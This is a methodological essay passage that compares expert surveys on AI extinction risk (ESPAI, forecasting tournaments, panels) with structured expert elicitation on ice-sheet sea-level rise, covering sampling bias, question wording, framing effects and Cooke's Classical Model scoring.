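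AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. About 10% chose the top answer, that it had been a particular interest of theirs. The most informative check comes from respondents who could not remember thinking about it or had discussed it a few times at most. Their median probability for extinction or similar disempowerment was also 5%.

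Excluding everyone who had thought about the issue at least a moderate amount leaves the median unchanged. It is therefore very unlikely that a small group of AI safety researchers raised the headline median by responding in disproportionate numbers.

It does not resolve the forum reader's objection, though, because removing the most engaged people from a sample does not add the unconcerned people who never joined it. A researcher who has thought little about AI risk but is curious enough to fill in a questionnaire on the future of AI may differ from an equally uninformed colleague who deletes the email because such speculation seems pointless.

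In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. If fewer than about 49% of the researchers who did not respond would have done the same, the median across everyone invited would be under 5%. A gap of nine percentage points between people who answer a survey and people who ignore it is plausible. Only a much larger gap would bring the median close to zero, so the finding that many AI researchers take the risk seriously is better supported than the median of 5%.

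Grace and colleagues report that a 2019 survey outside ESPAI, of researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, used the same five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Of 2,652 people invited, 524 took part, and their median for "extremely bad" was 2%. Opinion may have dipped between 2016 and 2022, or the two teams may have attracted somewhat different people. Either way, a median of 5% from this population should probably be read as "a few per cent".

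The organisers compared respondents with non-respondents where they could find personal details. Women were about two thirds as likely to take part as the average invitee and expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the population. People who had taken their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate, and their median estimate for extinction or disempowerment was higher, so their lower participation would make the survey's figure too low. Invitees with more than 1,000 citations took part at 69% of the average rate, though their opinions were close to everyone else's. Opinions differed more with length of service. Among respondents with 20 or more years in their field, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, ten percentage points fewer than in the whole sample.

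Comparisons like these can only detect bias that correlates with a recorded trait such as sex, seniority or nationality, so they would miss differences in attitude between people who share those traits. AI Impacts asked people why they had declined the 2024 round, but only 12 replied. Two of them said they declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such research, such as advocacy for slowing AI down. AI Impacts suggests a better test, which is to pay some researchers much more than $50 and estimate the effect. If the extra money brought in many more people and the median answer stayed about the same, bias from who chose to respond would be much less of a worry.

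### Tournaments and panels

Most of ESPAI's direct questions have no date by which anyone could check the answer. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, has run two projects that come closer to structured elicitation.

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, participants estimated how likely AI was to drive humanity extinct by 2100, a narrower question than those in ESPAI. They included 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk, 15 people who study existential risk in general, and 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Grace and colleagues report medians of 3% among AI experts, 2% among nuclear and biological experts, 4.75% among existential-risk experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

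The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. Both groups were small, and the organisers estimated how much each median might have varied if different people had taken part. The 95% interval is 0.49% to 10% for AI experts and 0.10% to 0.75% for superforecasters. The intervals overlap slightly, but a severalfold gap still looks more likely than no gap. The intervals don't measure how far either group might be from the truth.

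Unlike ESPAI, the tournament included people who already had a tested forecasting record, although that record comes from other questions and nobody has one on human extinction. The tournament also reported each group separately, which lets readers see the disagreement, but this is easily lost in retelling. IDM's 2026 news article *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that the tournament "put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 per cent". That was the AI experts' answer, but more than half of the participants were superforecasters, whose median was well under 1%.

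The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Many of its questions are about measurable events in the near future, so FRI can compare the answers with what happens. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives an example from spring 2026. Panel members estimated when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037.

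On this question the superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did. This may count against the explanation people sometimes give for their 0.38% figure for extinction, that they failed to see how capable AI will become. The two exercises took place four years apart, and superforecasters may have changed their minds about AI in between. But a person can also expect rapid progress without expecting extinction.

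Some LEAP questions are harder to score. For broad scenarios, such as "rapid" AI progress by 2030, panel members predict what share of the panel will later say that the scenario best matches the world. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. According to commenters under *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, FRI had to correct its report because it had presented this figure as the probability of rapid progress. The two can differ, since somebody who thinks rapid progress is 60% likely might still expect most of the panel to choose another scenario.

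A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) used the older Delphi method. Its 272 panelists came from 37 countries and included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists. They answered anonymously in three rounds in late 2025. The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk and, IDM reports, judged 18 of them more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

This sounds far more alarming than ESPAI's 10% for an event with no deadline, but the MIT team counted as a catastrophe anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of AI-assisted fraud could pass the financial threshold without killing anyone. In late spring 2026, FRI used a much higher threshold, the death of at least 10% of the world's population. Readers cannot compare percentages for "AI catastrophe" without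 knowing which of these events each one refers to.

### How the choice of respondents moves the answer

In February 2026, leaders and thinkers from the existential-risk and AI safety communities answered a survey on catastrophic AI risk before a summit on the topic. Among the 59 who agreed to have their answers published, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%.

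The other group was the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers asked them an adapted version of ESPAI's general question before the event began. The mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The paper attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend. Other possible causes it lists include that the question had an added qualification, that respondents chose from ranges instead of giving a number, and that AI had progressed for more than two years between the surveys.

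| Group | Event | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | not given |
| Nuclear and biological experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 2% | not given |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | not given |
| General existential-risk experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 4.75% | not given |
| AI authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% | 16.2% |
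| AI authors, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard audience | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 40 to 60% | 50.5% |

The highest median is more than a hundred times the lowest, but the groups did not all answer the same question at the same time. The 2022 tournament gives the cleanest comparison because its groups did. Its existential-risk experts gave a median about twelve times that of its superforecasters, so the choice of respondents alone can change the answer by an order of magnitude.

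The summit attendees and the AI authors of 2024 answered similar questions 14 months apart. Only the summit question had a deadline, 2100, which should make the probability lower, yet the attendees' median was two and a half times the authors' median. Developments in AI during 2025 may explain some of the difference, but I would guess that most of it reflects who goes to such a summit.

These results don't show which group is right. Someone who wanted a particular answer could get a high estimate by surveying summit attendees or a low one by surveying superforecasters, and could truthfully call either group well informed. Ice-sheet researchers have a milder version of this problem, since the American and European panels of 2018 broadly agreed, while superforecasters and AI safety researchers do not.

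### What kind of expertise the samples select

AI Impacts surveys people who have published at a leading AI venue. Anyone can check this criterion, and it keeps the organisers from picking people whose opinions they like. It does not select for skill at judging catastrophes, and Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in AI forecasting.

To estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction, a person has to judge how capable AI systems will become and whether developers will be able to control them. The estimate also depends on how companies and governments behave, how criminals or armies use the technology, and whether people could recover once a disaster had begun. A career in machine learning helps with the first two questions but gives no special insight into arms control or the resilience of food supplies.

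The ice-sheet experts had published on what they were asked to judge, and the organisers fixed the amount of warming, so the experts did not have to forecast emissions. If the organisers had asked for the probability that coastal civilisation will collapse, the glaciologists' publications would have been much less relevant, because the answer would have depended mostly on politics and engineering. The direct ESPAI questions are similarly broad.

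Many machine-learning researchers also don't specialize in the safety of the systems they build. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports another survey of the field, in which researchers rated their familiarity with AI safety on a five-point scale from "not familiar at all" to "very familiar". The average was moderate, even though the definition was broad enough to include making systems more robust and trustworthy. Researchers were presumably less familiar with arguments about extinction.

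Asking only people who have studied the risk closely could remedy this, but it could also select for people who were already worried. In ESPAI, respondents who had thought more about the risk gave somewhat higher probabilities. They may have learned something their colleagues had missed, or people who already found the danger plausible may have been more likely to read about it. The same doubt applies more strongly to the summit attendees, many of whom presumably chose their careers because they thought the risk was high. By contrast, probably few glaciologists began studying ice because they were already convinced that West Antarctica would collapse.

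In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave a median of 3% and experts on nuclear and biological risk gave 2%, with intervals that overlap almost completely. The AI experts' knowledge of neural networks seems to have made little difference to their estimate. Both medians were far above the superforecasters'. Specialists in any danger may overrate danger, or superforecasters, who earned their reputation on ordinary political and economic questions, may rely too heavily on the fact that things usually continue as before. I don't see how to choose between these explanations from the answers alone.

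ESPAI may also be missing the people who know most about the newest systems. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 round, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues. Their views may well differ from those of academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, 20 of whom named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth in AI's abilities.

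With only 25 interviews, that difference is at most suggestive. Including the missing company researchers could also shift ESPAI's figures in either direction. They may expect faster progress and therefore more danger, but they also chose to build the technology and may think it easier to control. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises a similar concern that expert surveys in general may include too many researchers who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. To settle the matter, organisers could recruit company researchers directly, as the ice-sheet team recruited people from particular modelling projects, and report their answers separately.

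## How the questions are worded and broken down

Estimates of AI risk can vary by a factor of about ten depending on who is asked, and by far more depending on how the question is asked. In one experiment, a public sample's median estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone fell by a factor of about 600,000 when the organisers changed the question's format and added some examples.

### One ice-sheet question, part by part

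In September 2017, Bamber and colleagues sent their experts a briefing note with a typical question from a follow-up to the 2012 study. The question was how many millimetres Greenland would add to sea level by 2100, relative to 2000–2010, if the world had warmed by 3 °C since pre-industrial times. The expert answered separately for snowfall, meltwater runoff and discharge (the flow of solid ice into the sea), giving the 5th percentile, the 95th and then the 50th for each. Morgan also recommends asking for the extremes first. The 2018 panels gave the same kinds of answers for warming of 2 °C and 5 °C.

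The experts estimated only how much the ice sheets' contribution to sea level would change from its 2000–2010 rate of 0.76 mm a year (0.56 mm from Greenland and 0.20 mm from West Antarctica). The analysts added this baseline afterwards. Over a century it comes to almost 8 cm, which would be counted twice if an expert had already included it. According to *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, the group agreed on this baseline at the first workshop.

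The fixed temperature path removes disagreement about how much the world will warm, but experts can still disagree about how much more the poles will warm than the global average. Each expert had to choose a multiplier for this, and the organisers asked which one they had used. Because the path is fixed, the panel's answers don't include the chance that the world reaches +5 °C, so a town that wants its overall flood risk has to get that probability from somewhere else.

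The organisers split the problem into three processes on each of three ice sheets:

| Process | Effect on sea level | Greenland | West Antarctica | East Antarctica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowfall (accumulation) | Lowers it | 3 percentiles | 3 percentiles | 3 percentiles |
| Meltwater runoff | Raises it | 3 percentiles | 3 percentiles | 3 percentiles |
| Solid ice flow (discharge) | Raises it | 3 percentiles | 3 percentiles | 3 percentiles |

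That makes 27 numbers for one date and one temperature path. With four dates and two paths, each expert had to give 216 numbers. The analysts then used these to calculate the total contribution. For example, if runoff from Greenland adds 90 mm, discharge adds 60 mm and extra snowfall removes 30 mm, the ice sheet contributes 120 mm.

An expert who gives only a total has to add up the parts mentally, and the parts can move in opposite directions. In a warmer world, Antarctica may get more snow while its glaciers flow faster. The breakdown also shows where experts disagree. Two experts might give the same total for West Antarctica but very different figures for discharge from its glaciers.

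In a separate questionnaire, the experts chose which of six mechanisms, including ice-cliff collapse and the support that floating shelves give, would matter most for each ice sheet in each century. They could also describe outcomes above their own 95th percentile that deserved attention. Their answers show some of the reasons their estimates have long tails.

### Specialists still misread the questions

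One expert on the European panel understood the three processes differently from how the questionnaire defined them and confirmed this when asked, so the organisers left out that expert's judgments. An American expert misread the baseline, which made their answers differ systematically from everyone else's. The organisers could not go back to this expert in time, so they removed the affected inputs.

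The second workshop also revealed a problem with the questionnaire, which defined discharge as the ice that crosses the grounding line. Where ice rests on rock below sea level, as it does in much of West Antarctica, seawater fills part of the space the ice leaves, so only the rest of the ice raises sea level. An expert who followed the definition literally would therefore give a larger number than the organisers wanted.

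Four of the 22 experts had done this, and the other 18 had given the effect on sea level. One of the four had a large weight in the final result, so the analysts corrected that expert's Antarctic figures with a ratio from an ice-sheet model. The correction looks reasonable, but it makes part of the panel's answer depend on a model.

Breaking the question into parts probably contributed to this confusion, because a question about West Antarctica's total effect on sea level would not have needed a definition of discharge. Each extra part gives experts another term to misread, and organisers should weigh that against the benefit of seeing how experts reach their totals.

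All of these people were specialists who had discussed the questions as a group before answering. Someone filling in an online survey alone has much less help, and the organisers are less likely to notice a mistake.

### ESPAI's extinction questions, part by part

ESPAI's three direct questions, as worded in Grace and colleagues, ask for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ only in the cause and the deadline. The first, general question gives future AI advances as the cause. The second gives human inability to control future advanced AI systems. The third repeats the first but adds a limit of 100 years.

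| Part of the question | Ice-sheet panel, 2018 | ESPAI's direct questions |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Change in sea level, in millimetres | Extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of power |
| Baseline | Average for 2000–2010 | None |
| Date | 2050, 2100, 2200 or 2300 | None in two versions, 100 years in the third |
| Assumed path | Warming that levels off at 2 °C or 5 °C in 2100 | None |
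| Breakdown | Three processes on three ice sheets | None |
| Answer | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | One probability |

AI Impacts deliberately chose the broad outcome to include futures that would in effect be the end of humanity even if some people were still alive. That aim is sensible, but the question does not define disempowerment. For example, AI systems might run every government and company while people live long, comfortable lives but can never take back control. One researcher might call this disempowerment and answer 20%, while another who expects the same future might not and answer 1%.

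AI Impacts tested the questions by having trial respondents explain aloud, as they took the survey, what they thought each question meant and how they would answer it. This is a good way to find accidental ambiguity, but it can't make "disempowerment" precise, because AI Impacts wanted the outcome to be broad.

Respondents also have to make their own assumptions about how AI develops. One might expect governments to stop dangerous projects, while another expects companies to race ahead. Both answers would be reasonable, but they would partly reflect the respondents' views of politics. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the organisers of the Harvard event qualified the general question with a parenthetical containing the word "unimpeded", which may have raised the answers.

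ESPAI does state conditions in other questions, such as the one about the five long-run outcomes. Its question about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive assumes that science continues without major disruption. Leaving the condition out of the extinction questions has one advantage, because a government ultimately wants to know the total risk, and an answer that assumes a particular path does not provide it.

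Readers can also compare the three versions to check whether the answers are consistent. Loss of control is only one way AI advances could cause extinction. An army could also cause extinction with AI weapons that obeyed every order. The loss-of-control version should therefore get a lower probability than the general version, but its median was 10% in both 2022 and 2023, while the general version's was 5%.

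Each respondent saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. The difference could be due to chance, particularly in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each version, but it went the same way in both years. Naming a specific danger may also have made the outcome easier to imagine.

The mean was less than two percentage points lower with the deadline, a surprisingly small difference. Perhaps most researchers think that if AI destroys humanity, it will do so within a century, or perhaps they hardly noticed the deadline. Either explanation would produce the same numbers, so the survey results can't show which is right.

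ESPAI asks for a single probability because extinction either happens or does not. Percentiles need a quantity that can take many values, such as sea level or the number of deaths. The format may matter when organisers want to identify good forecasters. *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* describes a simulation and a study in which 1,147 people answered 36 forecasting questions in both formats. In the simulation, it took fewer percentile questions than probability questions to measure forecasters' skill.

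### How framing changes the answers

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to different versions of several questions to see whether details that should not matter affect the answers. One test compared two ways of asking when an event would happen. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the event would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years.

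These are two ways of describing the same belief. A person who thinks high-level machine intelligence has a 50% chance of arriving within 20 years should answer "20 years" when asked how long until the chance reaches 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within 20 years. But in 2023, the people who gave years put the 50% point 17 years away, while the people who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. Asking for probabilities also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

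A larger gap appeared when AI Impacts changed how it described the event. The survey has two definitions of machines that outperform people at everything:

| Event | What machines can do better and more cheaply than people | Year with a 10% chance | Year with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence | Every task | 2027 | 2047 |
| Full automation of labour | Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 |

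Both definitions cover only what is technically feasible, leaving aside whether anyone would use the machines. An occupation consists largely of tasks, so if machines could do every one of a surgeon's tasks better and more cheaply, little of the occupation would seem to remain. Yet the 50% dates are 69 years apart, and the gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

Grace and colleagues do not know why the question about occupations produced a later date than the question about tasks. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue undisrupted. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. These prompts may have made them think of difficult cases they would otherwise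 have overlooked. If so, the later date could be the more considered one. But people may also picture an occupation as including its customs and legal status, although the question told them to ignore adoption.

A reader who sees only one of these dates will misjudge what the field expects. A newspaper could correctly report that AI researchers expect machines to overtake people by 2047, or that they don't expect it until the next century. Grace and colleagues accept that if such changes in wording greatly change the answers, even the average answer to any one question is not an accurate guide to what will happen.

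Question wording may also have affected the ice-sheet panel's answers without anyone noticing. Both workshops used the same questions in the same format, so we can't tell from the results how much a different wording would have changed them. If half of the experts had given the probability of more than one metre of sea-level rise instead of a 95th percentile, the tails of their distributions might have been longer or shorter. ESPAI's organisers deserve credit for looking for these effects and publishing the results.

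Some survey answers are not probabilities, although readers may treat them as such. Grace and colleagues asked how much concern 11 AI-related scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked highest, with 86% of respondents saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern. The figure for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, was 73%. A respondent might have been concerned because a scenario was likely, because it would be terrible, or both. The survey did not separate these reasons, so its results do not show that researchers think a flood of deepfakes would be worse than an engineered plague.

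A 2022 survey by Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it was plausible that decisions by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 respondents, 36% agreed. The question has a deadline and a fairly clear standard of severity, but some people call a 1% chance plausible and others would want 20%, so a government can learn little from the result about how large the risk is.

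### The "1 in X" experiment

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2023) surveyed 912 college graduates alongside their Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Williams, writing with the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the graduates as largely from the UK and the US. When they answered in percentages, their median probability was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

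In a follow-up survey, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including the chance of a fair coin landing on tails (1 in 2), the lifetime chance of being killed by lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and the chance of a random newborn becoming a US president (1 in 10 million). Participants then gave their own estimates by filling in the missing number in a "1-in-X" chance.

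| Event by 2100 | Median in percentages | Median as "1 in X", after examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5%, or 1 in 20 | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2%, or 1 in 50 | 1 in 30 million |

Both answers fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. The experiment introduced the rare examples and the new format together, so either one or the combination could have caused the drop. A better design would also give some people the same examples in percentages, and others the "1 in X" format with only common events such as rolling a six.

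The result does not show that the lower number is right. An example such as death by lightning may lead people to give tiny probabilities, just as a blank followed by a percent sign may lead them to give whole numbers between 1 and 99. A median of 1 in 30 million implies that AI is less likely to kill everyone this century than a random baby is to become president. Few people could justify that much confidence, or an estimate of exactly 2%.

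If AI researchers react the same way, ESPAI's medians could be far too high. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that a person who believes the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be odd if all of them meant something tiny. She allows that some answers of 0% and 1% may stand for probabilities far below 1%, but changing those answers would not affect the median and would hardly affect the mean.

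She adds that, to her knowledge, only one experiment has found an effect that large. And in ESPAI, researchers who had thought a lot about AI risk give estimates similar to or somewhat higher than their colleagues', when they should give lower ones if thinking about rare events reliably lowered people's estimates.

The college graduates also gave a median of 5% for extinction from all causes, while the other format produced 1 in 15 million. Grace's point about whole numbers cannot explain that gap. More likely, many of the graduates had no firm belief to round and took their sense of scale from the question.

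Her point about experienced researchers is better evidence, though it depends on who chose to study the risk in the first place. AI researchers also work with numbers every day, which Grace and colleagues think may make them less susceptible. The effect in researchers is therefore probably much smaller than in the public, but it could still be large. If changing the format moved their answers by a factor of 600, a thousandth of the factor found in the public, a median of 5% would become about 1 in 12,000.

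### Rewriting an extinction question

An ESPAI question written to the ice-sheet standard needs a measurable outcome, a date and a stated condition. One possible version is:

> Assume that by the end of 2040 machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and that governments regulate AI no more strictly than in 2026. What is the probability of each of these events before the end of 2100?
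>
> 1. The world's population falls by at least 10% within ten years.
> 2. It falls by at least 50% within ten years.
> 3. Fewer than 10,000 people remain alive.

Respondents then answer again, assuming that AI never gets more capable than it was in 2026. This second path works like the +2 °C path in the ice-sheet study. It also means nobody has to decide whether AI "caused" a disaster. If a war in 2070 kills a billion people, demographers can count the survivors even if experts argue for years about how much AI contributed.

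Suppose two invented researchers both answer 10% to ESPAI's general question. Their answers to the new one might be:

| Event before the end of 2100 | Ana, AI stays at 2026 level | Ana, machines do every task by 2040 | Ben, AI stays at 2026 level | Ben, machines do every task by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population falls by at least 10% | 3% | 8% | 3% | 20% |
| Population falls by at least 50% | 1% | 4% | 1% | 17% |
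| Fewer than 10,000 people alive | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 15% |

ESPAI would record Ana and Ben as agreeing. The new question shows that Ben thinks powerful AI would probably kill almost everyone if it killed many people at all. Ana gives near-extinction only 2% on the same path, so much of her original 10% must come from something else, perhaps a future in which people survive without any power. A government would want to prevent powerful AI from being built if it agreed with Ben, but might worry more about who controls it if it agreed with Ana.

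The new version asks for probabilities rather than percentiles because percentiles would hide the worst outcome. On the path with powerful machines, Ana gives an 8% chance to a population loss of at least 10% and a 4% chance to a loss of at least half, so her 95th percentile is between those two losses. It would be the same if she thought extinction was impossible. Percentiles worked for the ice sheets because the sea has to rise one metre before it can rise two, and an expert's 95th percentile gives some idea of the more extreme rises. Extinction, however, can be a separate outcome with its own small probability.

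The reworded question excludes a future in which people live comfortably but have no power, because the population might even grow. For anyone who thinks this is the most likely kind of AI catastrophe, the new question measures the wrong thing. Organisers could add a measure of power, such as whether people can still replace their governments, but experts would disagree about whether it captured what matters. The new question also excludes disasters after 2100.

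The condition is also harder to define than a temperature. The ice-sheet team could tell its experts most of what they needed to know with a curve of global warming. A path for AI would have to include what the systems can do, who owns them, how well developers can control them and how governments respond. The version above fixes only two of these, and someone would still have to judge when machines could do "every task". If the organisers specified everything, they would get precise answers about a future that is very unlikely to happen exactly as described. They would also need the probability of each path to work out the total risk.

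Six probabilities would take ESPAI respondents longer to give than one, and longer surveys may get fewer replies. A new question would also break a series that goes back to 2022. But ESPAI already assigns different versions of its questions at random, so AI Impacts could give the new version to a few hundred respondents and keep the old ones for everyone else. If half of that group answered in percentages and half in the "1 in X" format, the survey would also show whether AI researchers are as sensitive to the format as the college graduates were.

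## Testing experts on questions with known answers

An overconfident expert can give a bad answer even to a clear question. In Cooke's Classical Model, seed questions, which have known answers, are meant to identify such experts before anyone relies on their estimates. The 2018 ice-sheet panel answered 16 seed questions.

### What makes a good seed question

Hanea and Nane give a public health example in which experts in November 2019 have to forecast the share of European children who will be unvaccinated in 2030. If the World Health Organization was due to publish the figures for 2015 to 2018 that December, the organisers could also ask the experts about those years. Nobody could look up the answers in November, but an expert would need much the same knowledge as for the 2030 question.

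The best seed questions are predictions from the same field as the target questions. Organisers more often have to settle for unpublished past figures from that field or predictions from a neighbouring one. Past figures from a neighbouring field are the last resort. General-knowledge questions do not work. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) cites studies in which people's scores on almanac questions did not predict how well they judged quantities in their own field.

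The experts have to give ranges that reflect how much they know, even if they don't know the answers, so a question that only tests memory is a poor one. The original guidance was to ask eight to ten of these seed questions, but Hanea and Nane now recommend at least 15.

### Statistical accuracy

For each seed question the expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four intervals. If she judges her uncertainty well, then over many questions about 5% of the true answers will fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the median, 45% between the median and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Call these expected shares p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05), and call the shares that occurred s. The analysts measure the mismatch with this formula, where ln is the natural logarithm and an empty interval counts as zero:

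I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

The result is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The analysts multiply it by 2n, where n is the number of seed questions, because a given mismatch is stronger evidence if it persists over more questions. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, the product, 2nI, roughly follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability, under this distribution, that luck alone would produce a mismatch at least as large.

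The table applies the formula to five invented experts who each answered 16 seed questions.

| Expert | Below 5th | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | 2nI | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| David | 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 2.95 | 0.40 |
| Elena | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 8.57 | 0.04 |
| Farid | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16.35 | 0.001 |
| Greta | 0 | 2 | 13 | 1 | 10.69 | 0.01 |

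Farid has a quarter of the true answers in each interval, so I = 0.25 ln 5 + 0.25 ln 0.556 + 0.25 ln 0.556 + 0.25 ln 5, or about 0.511. Multiplying by 32 gives 16.35. Half of the true answers fell outside his 90% ranges, and a well-calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in a thousand tests. Greta's ranges missed one answer, but 14 of the 16 true answers were above her medians, so she guesses too low.

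Small differences between scores mean very little. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave the same answers to ten questions, except that one got four medians exactly right. An exact match counts as falling in the lower interval, so that expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83. No one can score higher than 0.83 on ten questions, because a perfect score would require half an answer to fall below the 5th percentile. The chi-square curve is also only a rough approximation for so few questions. Hanea and Nane therefore suggest treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

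Most experts don't reach that level. Of 322 experts in studies from before 2006, 73% scored below 0.05.

### Informativeness and the combined score

An expert can avoid a very low score by giving very wide ranges. If Clara's ranges had contained all 16 answers, with eight on each side of her medians, her statistical accuracy would still have been 0.34. The analysts therefore also score informativeness, which is how concentrated an expert's distribution is compared with a flat one.

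For each question they take a range wide enough to hold every expert's percentiles and the true answer, and usually extend it by 10% at each end. A flat distribution spreads the probability evenly over this range. If r₁ to r₄ are the fractions of the range that the expert's four intervals take up, her informativeness on that question is:

0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

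Suppose the answer is a percentage between 0 and 100. An expert who gives 30, 50 and 70 as her three percentiles scores 0.55 for informativeness, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. Hanea and Nane point out that percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, despite the wider 90% range, because the expert has put 45% of her probability between 15 and 17. This is useful for the ice sheets, because a glaciologist who thinks a collapse is improbable but possible can give a long upper tail without losing much informativeness.

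An expert's combined score is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their average informativeness, or zero if their statistical accuracy is below a chosen cut-off. Suppose Clara's average informativeness is 0.55, David's is 1.15 and Farid's is 2. Clara's combined score is 0.55 and David's is 0.46. Farid is the most informative of the three, but he scores zero because his statistical accuracy is below the cut-off of 0.01. If these three were the whole panel, Clara would get 54% of the weight and David 46%.

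### Why there is a cut-off

Without the cut-off, Farid would have had only 0.2% of the weight, so the cut-off makes almost no difference to this result. It is meant to discourage experts from narrowing their ranges to look more informative and gain influence, or from shifting them to push the result in the direction they favour.

Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, proves that under this rule an expert maximizes her long-run expected score by stating what she believes. If she states her real percentiles, she expects the observed shares to approach p. Her 2nI then stays in the normal range for a chi-square variable however many questions she answers, and her statistical accuracy averages about one half. If she states different percentiles, she expects the shares to approach values other than p, so the mismatch I approaches a positive number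 and 2nI keeps growing with n. Her statistical accuracy eventually falls below any cut-off, and her score is then zero however informative her answers are.

"Eventually" can mean many questions, though. Suppose she narrows her ranges so that one answer in five falls outside them instead of one in ten, split evenly between the two ends. If the shares come out exactly as she expects, her statistical accuracy is 0.70 after 16 questions, 0.03 after 100 and 0.0005 after 200. A real study would probably have too few questions to expose her. The proof shows that the rule doesn't reward dishonesty in principle, but organisers with 16 questions still have to rely largely on the experts' good faith.

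### How the ice-sheet experts scored

In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) show where the true answers to 16 seed questions fell in the distributions of 20 experts from the 2018 study. Applying the formula to their figures gives a best score of about 0.5 and a worst of about 0.00000001. Eight experts score above 0.01, and the published estimates also gave nonzero weight to eight experts.

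The best-scoring expert had one true answer outside their 90% ranges, and the worst had 12. Across all 20 experts, about four answers in ten fell outside, when only one in ten should have. The same pattern appears in other fields. Nane and Cooke plot 6,761 judgments from 49 studies in many fields, and far too many of the true answers are at the extreme ends of the experts' distributions.

The experts also made the same mistakes. On one question the true answer was above the 95th percentile given by 15 of the 20 experts, and on another it was below the 5th percentile given by 15. Nane and Cooke calculate that differences between questions explain 55% of the variation in where the true answers fell relative to the experts' estimates, while differences between experts explain less than 2%.

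That 2% reflects only whether an expert tends to guess high or low, so it doesn't show that the experts were interchangeable. An overconfident expert who misses in both directions can look neutral on average. For two experts on the panel, the true answers fell on average near the 49th percentile of their distributions, yet one had a statistical accuracy of 0.40 and the other was the worst on the panel.

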